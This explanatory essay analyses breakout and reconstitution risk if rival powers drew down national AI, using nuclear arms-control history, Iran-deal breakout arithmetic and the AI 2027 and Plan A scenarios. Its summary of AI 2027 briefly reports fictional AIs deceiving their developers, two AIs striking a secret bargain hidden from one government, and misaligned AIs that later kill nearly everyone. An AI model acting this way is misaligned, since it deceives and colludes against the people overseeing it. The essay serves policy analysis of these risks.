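# Breakout and Reconstitution Risk When Rival Powers Draw Down Their AI

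## What a drawdown of national AI would leave behind

A drawdown of national AI is an agreement between two or more rival powers to reduce the AI they each control. No government has entered one. After a drawdown, each side would still have some computer chips, some researchers and perhaps saved copies of the systems it had retired, and either might have hidden more. Joining is dangerous because a small hidden advantage could be decisive once the other side has given up most of its AI. But if a power can rebuild quickly, its rival has little to gain from cheating. Whether a drawdown could last depends largely on which of these effects is stronger.

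*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a work of forecasting fiction, describes such a handover in detail. It gives a month-by month account of what might happen if companies succeeded in automating AI research, with two endings. In the ending where the leading American company slows down to make its systems safer, the United States and China each have a superhuman AI by the middle of 2028, called Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 respectively. Under a treaty, the two AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose overriding aim is to enforce the treaty's terms, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Each country then swaps its old chips and AIs for the new ones under international monitoring, in increments timed so that both finish at about the same moment and neither can profit by backing out halfway. The exchange takes several months, and in October 2028 the new chips are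 still a minority.

An official in Beijing that October would have reason to worry, because most of the old American chips are still running Safer-4, and a saved copy of it could outlive every chip that is scrapped. An official in Washington could have the same worry about DeepCent-2. *AI 2027* argues that the parties "need not track down every last chip", because once a large majority of chips on both sides run the joint system, an attacker would first have to win something like a civil war against the AI in its own data centres. This argument holds if the chips still running the old AIs stay few compared with those running the joint system, and if the joint system does what its designers intended.

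The story gives limited support to either condition. In December 2027, seven months before the treaty, the diplomats in *AI 2027* consider a pause, a merged research project and an international inspectorate, but adopt none of them because neither government believes that technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty. By July the superhuman AIs have made a compelling case for verification, which the story doesn't explain. The treaty is also partly a cover for a private bargain over the resources of outer space, made between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2, which cares nothing for China. The White House knows about this bargain, but Beijing has been given only the public version. In the other ending, where nobody slows down, the two countries hold much the same ceremony, but with a Consensus-1 that serves two misaligned AIs and later kills nearly everyone. *AI 2027* is presented as prediction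 and expressly not as advice. It is useful here because it shows concretely what each side could have kept.

### The parts of an AI capability

Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day. Each is a neural network, a vast set of numbers called weights that determine what the system produces from a given input. A working system depends on its weights, the chips that do its arithmetic, the factories that make those chips, the researchers and their methods, and a great deal of electricity.

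Training sets a model's weights. The network predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this over roughly an internet's worth of text. Further rounds teach the model to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. Developers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *AI 2027* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as much. An Nvidia H100, a common reference point for AI chips, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training if it reaches 40% of its rated speed. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would need about 58 days to repeat GPT-4's training, and one thousand would need about nineteen months. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models have taken much more computation to train.

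Running a model takes fewer resources than training one. It requires the finished weights and enough chips to hold and run them, but no training data and hardly any research staff. The thousand chips that would need nineteen months to train a GPT-4 could run saved copies of it as soon as they were installed. With more chips, a violator could run more copies or run them faster. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company runs 400,000 copies of its best model at 75 times human speed in February 2028. A hidden stock of chips is therefore far more useful to a violator who has also saved an old model.

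Chips are the easiest part of a national AI programme for a rival to count. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an outline of a possible US-Chinese deal on AI, only a few companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories, including those of TSMC, Intel and SMIC, make them. Most existing chips are in giant data centres. Nobody can copy a chip without such a factory, which is large, slow to build and easy to find. Large data centres also need heavy electrical connections, which are hard to disguise and give a rival another way to check.

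In *AI 2027*, the United States holds about 70% of the world's AI-relevant computing capacity, but its national project can easily absorb only 50% of the world's total. The other 20% sits in small clusters, does critical work elsewhere, or is otherwise too hard to gather and secure. These figures are estimates within a scenario, and chips that are hard to centralise are not necessarily hard to find. Still, if a government would struggle to collect two-sevenths of its own country's AI computing capacity, foreign inspectors should not expect to account for every chip.

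The destruction of model weights is hard to verify. In *AI 2027*, the model that Chinese spies want to steal is a file of several terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Copies are exact and leave the original in place, so a government that destroys one copy in front of inspectors has not shown that no others exist. Weights also do not wear out, though a saved model falls behind as newer ones appear. A retired model can be put back to work, as happens in the scenario when the American company shuts down Agent-4, which it has caught deceiving its staff, and restarts the older Agent-3.

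Inspectors can count researchers but can't measure what they know, and that knowledge affects what a given number of chips can do. Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms. As an illustration, they suppose that the computation needed to train a model of GPT-4's class halves every year. At that rate, one-eighth as many chips would be enough after three years, or 1,250 H100s instead of the 10,000 above. Know-how can fade as people retire or move to other work, but automating research would store much of it in model weights, where it would last. In the scenario, AIs do all of the AI research in both countries by the end of 2027, so a saved copy of one could serve as a research staff.

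### The floor, and the ways of leaving it

The floor is the level of declared national capability that the agreement lets each side keep. It cannot sensibly be zero, because hospitals, banks, weather services and telephone networks would go on using computers during a drawdown, many of them running modest AI, and some of the chips that serve them could run a forbidden model instead. The negotiators therefore have to choose a level and a unit to state it in. A floor stated in chips is the easiest to check, but the capability it permits grows as methods improve. A limit on what models can do more directly addresses what people fear, but it requires testing every model, including any that a party has not disclosed.

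Breakout is a party's move from the permitted level to a prohibited capability, and it may be open or secret. Suppose that in October 2028 one government halts the exchange of chips, expels the monitors and puts its old AI back on every old chip it still has. This is open breakout. The rival knows within hours, and what matters is how fast it can respond. Suppose instead that the government completes the exchange but secretly keeps a warehouse of old chips and a drive with the old model on it. These are a hidden stock, meaning chips, weights or weapons that a party kept and did not declare. Using them would be secret breakout, and the violator may make a lot of progress before anybody notices.

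A party that has kept no prohibited capability can also break out if it has latency, which is the ability to build a capability it does not now have. A country with chip factories, engineers and spare electricity has a good deal of latency even if it has scrapped every frontier model. Reconstitution is the use of latency to regain a capability that the country gave up. A party may reconstitute to break the agreement or to respond to a rival's breach, and the preparations could look much the same from outside. The violator's lead is the time during which it has the prohibited capability and its rival does not.

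Deterrence means discouraging an act by the prospect of a response that would do the actor more harm than the act could bring benefit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a version for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which a state that bids for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Their proposal concerns states that are still competing and have large projects that rivals can sabotage. After a drawdown, the threat is harder to carry out because the target may be a stock whose location or existence the other side does not know.

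### Why nuclear abolition is the place to start

Strategists have studied a similar problem with nuclear weapons since the 1940s. A government can dismantle a warhead, but its physicists still know how to build one, and the uranium or plutonium still exists in some form. Anyone who argued for abolishing nuclear weapons therefore had to say what would happen if a state rebuilt them or had kept a few back. Some proposed using the ability to rebuild as a deterrent in place of the weapons, while their critics feared a race to rearm in the first serious crisis. Both arguments apply to AI with little change, because they depend on what each rival has left, what it can see and how quickly it can act.

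Warheads and AI systems are themselves less alike. A violator could run a single saved model on every chip it has, but nobody can make a second warhead by copying the first. The design of a basic fission bomb has also been settled for decades, so the value of a hidden bomb depends little on current research. The value of a hidden stock of AI chips depends on it much more, because better methods would make the stock more dangerous, while a joint successor that kept improving could surpass it. Nuclear disarmament can also be pictured as a count of zero weapons, which is harder to do for an AI drawdown.

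### Where diplomacy stands

No state has agreed to a drawdown, and the talks between the two leading AI powers concern much smaller matters. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had cautioned against expecting a treaty. The talks produced none, but the two sides agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. After a summit late that month, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The governments then set the next round for 27 November. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's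 *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he also hoped to compare methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if both governments fully honour the agreement, it restricts only how they use AI. It doesn't require either to give up any chips or models, so it creates no reduced level of AI capability from which either could break out.

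The two governments are moving apart on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described the military understanding as separate from the contest for AI supremacy. He added that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. If that effort succeeds, a later drawdown would require counting chips from two separate industries, and American sales records would be little help in counting the Chinese ones.

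After the September summit, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire suggested that its limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, and a government that believes this has little reason to freeze the race at this point.

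## How breakout and rebuilding are timed

How far ahead a violator gets depends on four lengths of time. Let B be the time a violator needs to reach the prohibited capability, counted from the day it starts. Let D be the time from that same day until its rival detects the violation, C the time the rival then takes to decide on a response, and R the time the rival needs to rebuild the capability it gave up. The violator finishes after B. The rival finishes after D + C + R, because it doesn't start rebuilding until it has noticed the violation and made up its mind. The gap between them is the violator's lead:

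lead = D + C + R − B

If the result is negative, the rival finishes first despite its late start, and the violator has no lead.

A lead is useful to the violator only if it lasts long enough to exploit. Let E be the time the violator needs, after acquiring the prohibited capability, to gain a lasting advantage from it, for instance by disabling its rival's chip factories. The prospect of the rival rebuilding deters a breakout only if the lead is shorter than E, because otherwise even very good rebuilt systems would arrive too late to prevent that advantage.

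### A worked example

Suppose, for example, that detecting a breakout takes three months, deciding to rebuild takes one more, and each side needs twelve months to regain the capability. The violator finishes in month 12 and its rival in month 16, so the lead is four months. The rival decides in month 4, which also leaves it eight months to threaten, bargain or attack before the breakout is complete.

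Now suppose both sides keep larger reserves, which cut R and B to three months each. The lead is still four months because the two changes cancel out, but the violator now finishes at the end of month 3, just as the rival detects the violation. The rival is too late to stop the breakout, so it can only rebuild and hope that E is longer than four months.

The table covers these two cases and two unequal ones, all with invented figures in months. The last column gives the time left to stop the breakout once the rival has decided to act.

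| Case | D | C | R | B | Lead | B − D − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides slow | 3 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Both sides fast | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Only the violator fast | 3 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 13 | −1 |
| Only the rival fast | 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 | −5 | 8 |

The violator's lead grows by one month for every month by which the rival's time, R, exceeds the violator's, B. If a hidden stock cuts the violator's time to three months while the rival still needs twelve, the lead grows from four months to thirteen. If the rival needs three months and the violator twelve, the rival is ready five months earlier, so the violator gains nothing by cheating.

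With equal reserves, the lead is D + C. The amount each side keeps therefore matters less than whether the amounts are equal, how quickly the two sides notice and decide, and how long E is. The amount still affects the chance of stopping a breakout before it succeeds, but that chance disappears when both sides are fast.

The formula leaves out some possibilities, such as a rival starting to rebuild on mere suspicion, which would shorten the lead, or the violator sabotaging the rebuilding, which would lengthen it. Neither side knows all the figures. In the slow case, a government that expects to stay hidden for twelve months instead of three would expect a lead of thirteen months, and it might cheat because of that belief even if the belief is wrong.

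Proposals for nuclear disarmament have assumed very different values of R. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010) quotes two RAND analysts who imagined the major powers planning to rebuild hundreds of weapons or more in "a matter of months". He also quotes the strategist Michael Mazarr, whose scheme would let states reassemble a few dozen weapons from stored parts within days or weeks. A violator could reassemble them just as quickly, so inspectors might have only days to notice.

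### The one-year figure in the Iran deal

Governments have tried to estimate B before, most prominently for Iran. In 2015 Iran and six world powers reached a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which American officials defended largely in terms of "breakout time". The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* defined this as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, for one weapon. It estimated breakout time at two to three months before the deal and said the deal would keep it at a year or more for at least ten years.

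The calculation starts with the work needed to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope U-235, and a weapon typically uses uranium enriched to about 90%. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, calculated Iran's timeline in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. By the agency's convention, one bomb takes about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of work. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, did between 0.75 and 1 unit a year. At the higher rate, the 9,000 machines then running would need six to seven months. Starting from Iran's large stock of uranium enriched to 3.5% would cut this to three months, and also switching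 on another 9,000 idle machines would cut it to four to six weeks.

The deal cut the centrifuges Iran could enrich with to 5,060 IR-1s, and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, enriched to 3.67%. At one unit each a year, 5,060 machines take almost exactly a year to do 5,000 units of work, and at 0.75 units they take nearly sixteen months. The limit on the stock was essential to this result, because with a big enough stock Iran could have skipped most of that year's work. Richard Nephew, who had worked on the American side of the talks, explained in Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* that 60–70% of the work for a bomb is done in enriching natural uranium to about 4%.

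American officials wanted a breakout time of a year so that they could respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, as saying the goal was to leave enough time "to generate an international response". Heinonen divided breakout time into detection time and action time. If Iran did not hide its work, he expected inspectors to notice within two weeks at worst, and the agency's board to need another week or two for any formal step. If Iran did hide its work, analysing environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and explanations at least one more. He estimated breakout time at seven to eight months under the terms the press was then reporting, and thought a concealed violation would leave only three or four months to act.

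Under the Iran deal, the United States already had its weapons and aircraft and didn't have to rebuild anything, so American officials only had to check whether B exceeded D + C by enough to leave time for sanctions or an attack. After an AI drawdown, both rivals would have given up the capability, so R would count as well.

### What the figure left out

The one-year figure covered only the material. According to the Congressional Research Service, US intelligence agencies estimated in 2015 that the remaining steps to a weapon would also take Iran about a year, but they assumed that Iran could take those steps while it was enriching, so a finished weapon would take about a year in total. Other estimates were longer. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, when Iran had already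 exceeded the deal's limits. The assessment estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to build a bomb. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that the one-year figure also left out plutonium, because Iran had not finished the reactor that would have made it.

More seriously, the calculation assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government had long thought it more likely to use secret ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither Washington nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence of secret production. Heinonen also described a mixed route, in which Iran would enrich uranium part of the way in a known plant and finish in a small hidden one. Outsiders know neither B nor D for a plant they haven't found, and the same would be true of a hidden stock of AI chips.

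Critics disputed the twelve-month figure even for the declared plants. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that a bomb could use 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27, which would cut the time to six months. He calculated that it would fall to four months if Iran also converted a sixth of its solid, nearly 20%-enriched uranium back into gas, and to three if it also reinstalled 1,000 of its better centrifuges from storage during the first two months.

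Graham Allison and Gary Samore had answered an earlier version of this argument in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*. They said the deal would require Iran to dilute or export the enriched uranium, and that a first-time bomb maker would need more material than an expert. They accepted that Iran could reassemble stored centrifuges in weeks or months, but said inspectors would catch it immediately. In Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, Nephew added that officials had already allowed for installation time. Iran had installed about 5,000 centrifuges in one year and 6,000 the next, and nearly 13,000 would be in storage.

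Nephew's point is about B, and the installation record supports him, though a government in a hurry might install faster than it has before. Immediate detection reduces D but doesn't lengthen B, so it helps only if somebody acts within the three months Kuperman gives for B. Kuperman was describing an open breakout anyway, and agreed that inspectors would see it.

Nephew also opposed Kuperman's proposal to destroy the spare centrifuges, because Iran would then have demanded factories to replace machines that wore out, and a legitimate centrifuge industry would have made a secret one harder to spot. So a measure that lengthens B for the declared programme can also lengthen D for a hidden one.

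The two sides also disagreed, in effect, about E. Kuperman imagined Iran announcing after three months that it had a bomb and would use it against anyone who attacked its plants. Other governments would be unable to rule this out, and Iran could go on enriching behind the threat. Nephew replied that a state is in its most precarious position when it has one crude device, because it invites an attack it can't survive. Gary Gambill, a critic of the deal, argued in FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) that Iran would need to test its first device to be believed, which would use up the only material it had. If Nephew and Gambill are right, a state would have enough uranium for one bomb well before it gained a useful advantage.

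### Whether more time helps

A longer breakout time is useful only if the other side has a response that needs the time. The International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, argued that the United States could launch air strikes within days, so it made little practical difference whether Iran was six, twelve or twenty-four months from a bomb's worth of material. Iran's breakout time had also been under six months for about four years without Iran rushing to build a weapon. Gambill suggested that a long window might even weaken deterrence, because Iran would expect months of bargaining instead of prompt attack. But JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank, warned that with less than two months, the United States and its partners might struggle to detect a breakout and respond effectively.

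These arguments are consistent if B has to exceed D + C plus the time the chosen response takes. Extra months beyond that add little. A government that relies on air strikes needs a few weeks, while one that relies on economic pressure may need most of a year. Even then, the pressure may not work. In Senate testimony, Albright (2015), a specialist on Iran's nuclear programme, doubted that restoring sanctions would make Iran reverse a breakout already under way.

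The decision can also take longer than planners expect. Heinonen warned of a "creep-out", in which Iran would exceed the limits a little at a time. Under a 2013 interim agreement, Iran was supposed to keep its stock of 3.5% enriched uranium gas below 7.5 tons. No inspection report up to March 2015 had shown the stock below that level, yet this had not led to a crisis. A violator that moves in small enough steps may gain more from a long C than from a long D.

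After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded its limits, and by March 2022 the United States estimated Iran's breakout time at as little as one week. (Strikes on Iran's plants in 2025 and 2026 have left the current figure unclear.) State Department officials said that returning to the old limits would lengthen the time again, but not to a full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service also attributes the difference to knowledge Iran had gained, which inspectors cannot remove.

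### Why B is harder to state for AI

Kuperman and his critics agreed that uranium was the material to measure, though they disagreed about whether a bomb takes 13 or 27 kg of it. AI has no comparable quantity. A government might want to prohibit systems that can do AI research without human help or break into well-defended military networks. Such abilities have to be identified by testing, and two governments could disagree about which test to use and what counts as passing.

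Drafters of agreements therefore use substitutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aims to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, mainly by limiting the scale of AI training and restricting some research. A limit on training scale has the same weakness as a floor stated in chips, because it permits more capability as methods improve. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, allows for rapid progress of this kind, which would make B fall every year even when both sides obey the limit.

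Better centrifuges had a similar effect in Iran, but a centrifuge has to be built and installed. Heinonen thought Iran would need at least three years to run its most advanced centrifuges on a semi-industrial scale. An improved training method is software, so a violator can use it on every chip it already has.

A second way to define B is as the time to a performance milestone. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, does this in its work on Plan A, the US-Chinese deal that it recommends. *AI 2040* describes how such a deal could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. To judge the danger of cheating, the group estimates the chance that a secret project would reach "TED-AI", meaning AI that outperforms top human experts, before anyone detected it. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that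 the leading companies had before the deal. The estimate depends on a model of how research speeds up, which researchers can't check the way they can check a centrifuge's output. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

B could also become very short. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines what would happen if the deal broke down and a party started an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce still better systems. Under Plan A, the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing while software progress is paused. Computing power rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year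 would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033, taking about two weeks, and about 600 times faster in 2040, taking a day or less. A violator could also immediately use all the methods that researchers had published but the deal had banned.

A drawdown would not let chips pile up this way, so Forethought's figures are too pessimistic for it. The points about banned methods and delay still apply, though. Suppose, again with invented figures, that R and B are both two weeks, detection takes four weeks and a decision takes one. The lead is only five weeks, but the violator has the capability for two weeks before its rival detects the violation. Detecting a well-hidden project may take longer than four weeks, since Harack and colleagues find that states can't reliably learn what computations a rival is running unless the rival cooperates.

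Whether five weeks is a long lead depends on E, which is even less certain than B. Forethought thinks a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage, in which case five weeks is far too long. If turning better AI into military power still requires building factories and weapons, E could be years, and the rival would have time to catch up. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a US-Chinese agreement on AI is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead would last. That uncertainty may discourage cheating, but it also means neither government can say how short a lead would have to be to be safe.

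## Why a small hidden stock may matter more near zero

A hidden stock shortens B, the time a violator needs to reach the prohibited capability, whatever floor the agreement sets. Many strategists have thought that a hidden stock also matters more when the floor is low, because a stock too small to make much difference beside large declared forces could be decisive when there are none. If they are right, the last steps of a drawdown are the most dangerous.

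### Ten hidden warheads

Suppose one of two nuclear powers hides ten warheads. If each side openly keeps 5,000, the cheat has 5,010, and the extra ten hardly matter. If each keeps fifty, the cheat has sixty. If both have agreed to keep none, the cheat has the only ten warheads in the world.

The argument that the last case is the worst has four premises: some hidden stock survives any inspection, that stock does not shrink as the declared forces shrink, a side's advantage depends on the ratio of its forces to its rival's, and the violator can use its advantage before the rival responds.

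Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote in 1960 that any violation has to be small as a percentage of the forces that balance each other. Ten warheads are 0.2% of 5,000 but 20% of 50, and at zero the percentage is undefined. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote about comprehensive arms limitation in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*. The Wiesner curve, named after him, plots the inspection an agreement needs against the forces it permits, and it rises as the forces fall.

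Kahn's percentages give a rough version of the curve. If each side will tolerate a hidden stock of up to a tenth of the floor (an invented figure), then with a floor of 5,000 warheads, inspectors need to be able to find a hidden stock of more than 500, which would be hard to store and guard in secret. With a floor of fifty, they need to be able to find six. At zero, they would have to find a single warhead, which no inspectorate could promise to do.

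American officials later used a similar standard to judge treaties. In 1988, while the Senate was considering a ban on intermediate-range missiles, the negotiator Paul Nitze said that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant Soviet violation in time to respond and deny Moscow the benefit. James Baker, as Secretary of State, repeated this standard for a later treaty and added that inspectors should detect patterns of marginal violations. The Nitze-Baker test therefore accepts some cheating, but it requires the response to come before the violator benefits. Where the response is to rebuild, this means the lead must be shorter than E.

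The test does not define what makes a violation militarily significant. If significance is measured as a percentage, the test becomes impossible to pass near zero. If it depends on what a given number of weapons can do, ten warheads might be insignificant at any floor, or significant at every floor where the other side cannot retaliate.

### Whether the stock survives, and at what size

Some hidden stock is likely to survive the first inspections. When the US Energy Department added up half a century of plutonium in 1996, its records and its stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes. Measurement errors and material lost in waste can explain such a gap, so it is not evidence of theft or concealment. But 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 350 bombs at 8 kg each, the IAEA's convention for plutonium. A government with accounts like these could not prove to a suspicious rival that it had kept nothing.

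Chips are easier to trace. The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. These estimates come from people who favour a deal, and how many chips a government could hide needs separate examination, but even these estimates leave some chips unaccounted for.

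The missing 1.5% is a share of the old stock, so a lower floor makes the hidden chips a larger threat relative to the declared ones. Suppose each side starts with 100 million H100-equivalents and inspectors miss 1.5% of them, or 1.5 million. If the agreement then cuts each side to one million, a side that has concealed all 1.5 million has more hidden chips than declared ones. To keep the hidden stock within a tenth of the floor, the agreement could go no lower than 15 million. To meet the same limit with a floor of one million, inspectors could miss no more than one chip in a thousand.

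The calculation assumes that the hidden stock stays the same size, but it may well shrink over time. Warheads need maintenance, partly because many designs use tritium, half of which decays in about twelve years. Chips fail too, and a violator would have trouble replacing them if nobody was making new ones. Detection may also improve. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project expects the parties to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, thanks to lie detectors and to checks on computing that don't reveal what is being computed. Neither tool yet exists in a form that two rival governments would trust.

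A very low floor could help inspectors. If a treaty permits a million chips, inspectors who find a truckload must check the serial numbers before they can tell whether it is a violation. Under a complete ban, a single working rack is enough. In the case of Iran's centrifuges, however, Nephew thought that a legitimate industry made a secret one easier to spot. Both effects seem real. A complete ban makes the evidence clearer once inspectors find it, but it also removes the staff, sales records and routine visits that might lead them to it.

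If ten hidden warheads are worth little against a rival with 5,000 but a great deal against a rival with none, a government has more reason to hide ten as the drawdown proceeds. The hidden stock might then grow during the drawdown, contrary to the argument's assumption that it stays constant.

### What a few secret weapons could do

A secret weapon cannot coerce anyone until its owner reveals it and makes a threat, and the rival then starts to respond. Jonathan Schell, a disarmament activist, proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) a world without nuclear weapons but with the means to make them. As Ford reports, Schell expected threatened nations to answer any sudden build-up with one of their own, so that the opposing arsenals would cancel each other out much as they did in the Cold War. It is an open question whether the race to rebuild would be this orderly.

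George Perkovich and James Acton, who wrote a long study of abolition, have also questioned how much a state could extract from others with a few secret weapons. Ten warheads could kill millions of people, but they could not occupy a country or destroy a great power's conventional forces. Each warhead the violator used would leave it with fewer, and its enemies would have strong reason to keep fighting. The violator would also have to convince the other side that its weapons worked, a difficulty Gambill raised in Iran's case.

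The only nuclear monopoly so far gives these doubts some support. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The case is imperfect because Washington never issued an ultimatum backed by the bomb, and Stalin might have gone further if the Americans had not had it. The American monopoly was also public, so the Soviet Union could prepare for it, whereas a secret stock would come as a surprise.

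If its rival planned to rebuild, a violator could also target the few plants that rebuilding depended on, rather than cities. Ten warheads might destroy those plants, and R would grow from months to years. This is the strongest argument that a handful of weapons could bring a lasting advantage. It depends on the rival having concentrated its plants in a few places that the violator can find, which the rival can change.

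In his foreword to the Daedalus issue, Wiesner gave a more general reason to doubt that a lead would last long. He observed that the Soviet Union had matched each American advance, and that neither country would lag behind for long. But both powers were then spending heavily on new weapons. After years of disarmament, the victim of a breakout would have to restart its programme before it could catch up.

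The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that abolition would be less safe than small arsenals that can survive an attack. In the earlier case, where each side keeps fifty warheads and one hides ten more, the value of that sixty-to-fifty advantage depends on whether the honest side's warheads can survive. If twenty of them are on submarines at sea, the attacker cannot find them and would still face those twenty in return, so it gains nothing useful by cheating. But if all fifty are at ten known bases, the hidden ten could in principle destroy every one, and the attacker would still have its declared fifty.

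For warheads, then, the ratio is a poor guide at any level above zero. An honest side is safe from a modest violation if it has enough survivable weapons, and may be in danger without them even if its arsenal is large. It loses this protection once it has no survivable weapons left. Glaser's objection to abolition is therefore stronger than the argument from percentages, since it holds even if a violator with sixty warheads gains nothing over a rival with fifty. This also suggests a remedy short of abandoning disarmament, which is to stop at a small number of weapons and make them hard to destroy.

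### The same arithmetic with chips

The table shows what a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would add at four floors.

| Declared by each side | Hidden stock as a share of it | Violator's total compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.1% | 1.001 to 1 |
| 1 million | 10% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 2 to 1 |
| None | no percentage exists | a monopoly |

*AI 2040* is near the top of this table. In the branch of the story where China cheats, the AI Futures Project assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the hidden chips are 0.25% of the total, or 0.5% of the half that goes to AI research. Plan A lets the world's stock of chips keep growing, so the percentage falls further each year. If the world had cut its declared chips to five million, the same covert project would equal 10% of that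 number.

Removing a large shared stock can change the balance even when nobody has cheated. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's working AI compute and China 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. The countries also hold chips in storage, in proportions that date from before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China 8%. Forethought points out that if the deal broke down and the parties destroyed the working data centres, only the stored chips, which had been a minor part of the balance, would remain, and the American advantage would rise to about ten to one.

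### 100,000 GPUs under two plans

The AI Futures Project has had to compare its Plan A with a plan that goes much closer to zero. In the comments on its announcement of *AI 2040*, a reader asked why governments determined enough to adopt Plan A would not dismantle the chip supply chain instead. They would destroy the chip factories, the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, the equipment for making those machines, and a large share of existing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. They would also disperse the engineers. The reader expected that if the deal later failed, everyone would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, a separate essay, argues for the same policy as a way to avoid choosing between mass surveillance and unchecked access to dangerous AI.

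A member of the project replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised a problem. A covert project with, say, 100,000 GPUs would confer little strategic advantage under Plan A, and it might confer a good deal after dismantling. The reply imagines the world in 2040, when people have learned to live without the chips and talks on restarting AI have stalled. The covert project has spent the decade making its algorithms ten to a hundred times better. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow a few years later. The project member did not think it obvious that events would go this way. (A GPU made in 2030 would probably do the work of several H100s, so this stock would be larger than the one in the table.)

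Suppose the covert project needs thirteen years, its rival finds it in the tenth, and the rival decides at once but needs fifteen years to rebuild. By the formula, the lead is 10 + 15 − 13, or twelve years. Under Plan A, the rival's chips would already be running, and R could be only weeks. The hidden stock is the same in both cases, so the danger comes from the rival's slow recovery. However, the rival would still have three years to stop the project by other means.

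The reader who had proposed dismantling thought it more than 70% likely that spies would uncover a covert project, after which somebody would very probably bomb it. The reader argued that two governments that had blown up their own lithography machines would plainly be serious, and that both would be afraid of AI. Another participant objected that fear does not remove the incentive to cheat. Governments that find AI more dangerous will agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain power by going somewhat above it.

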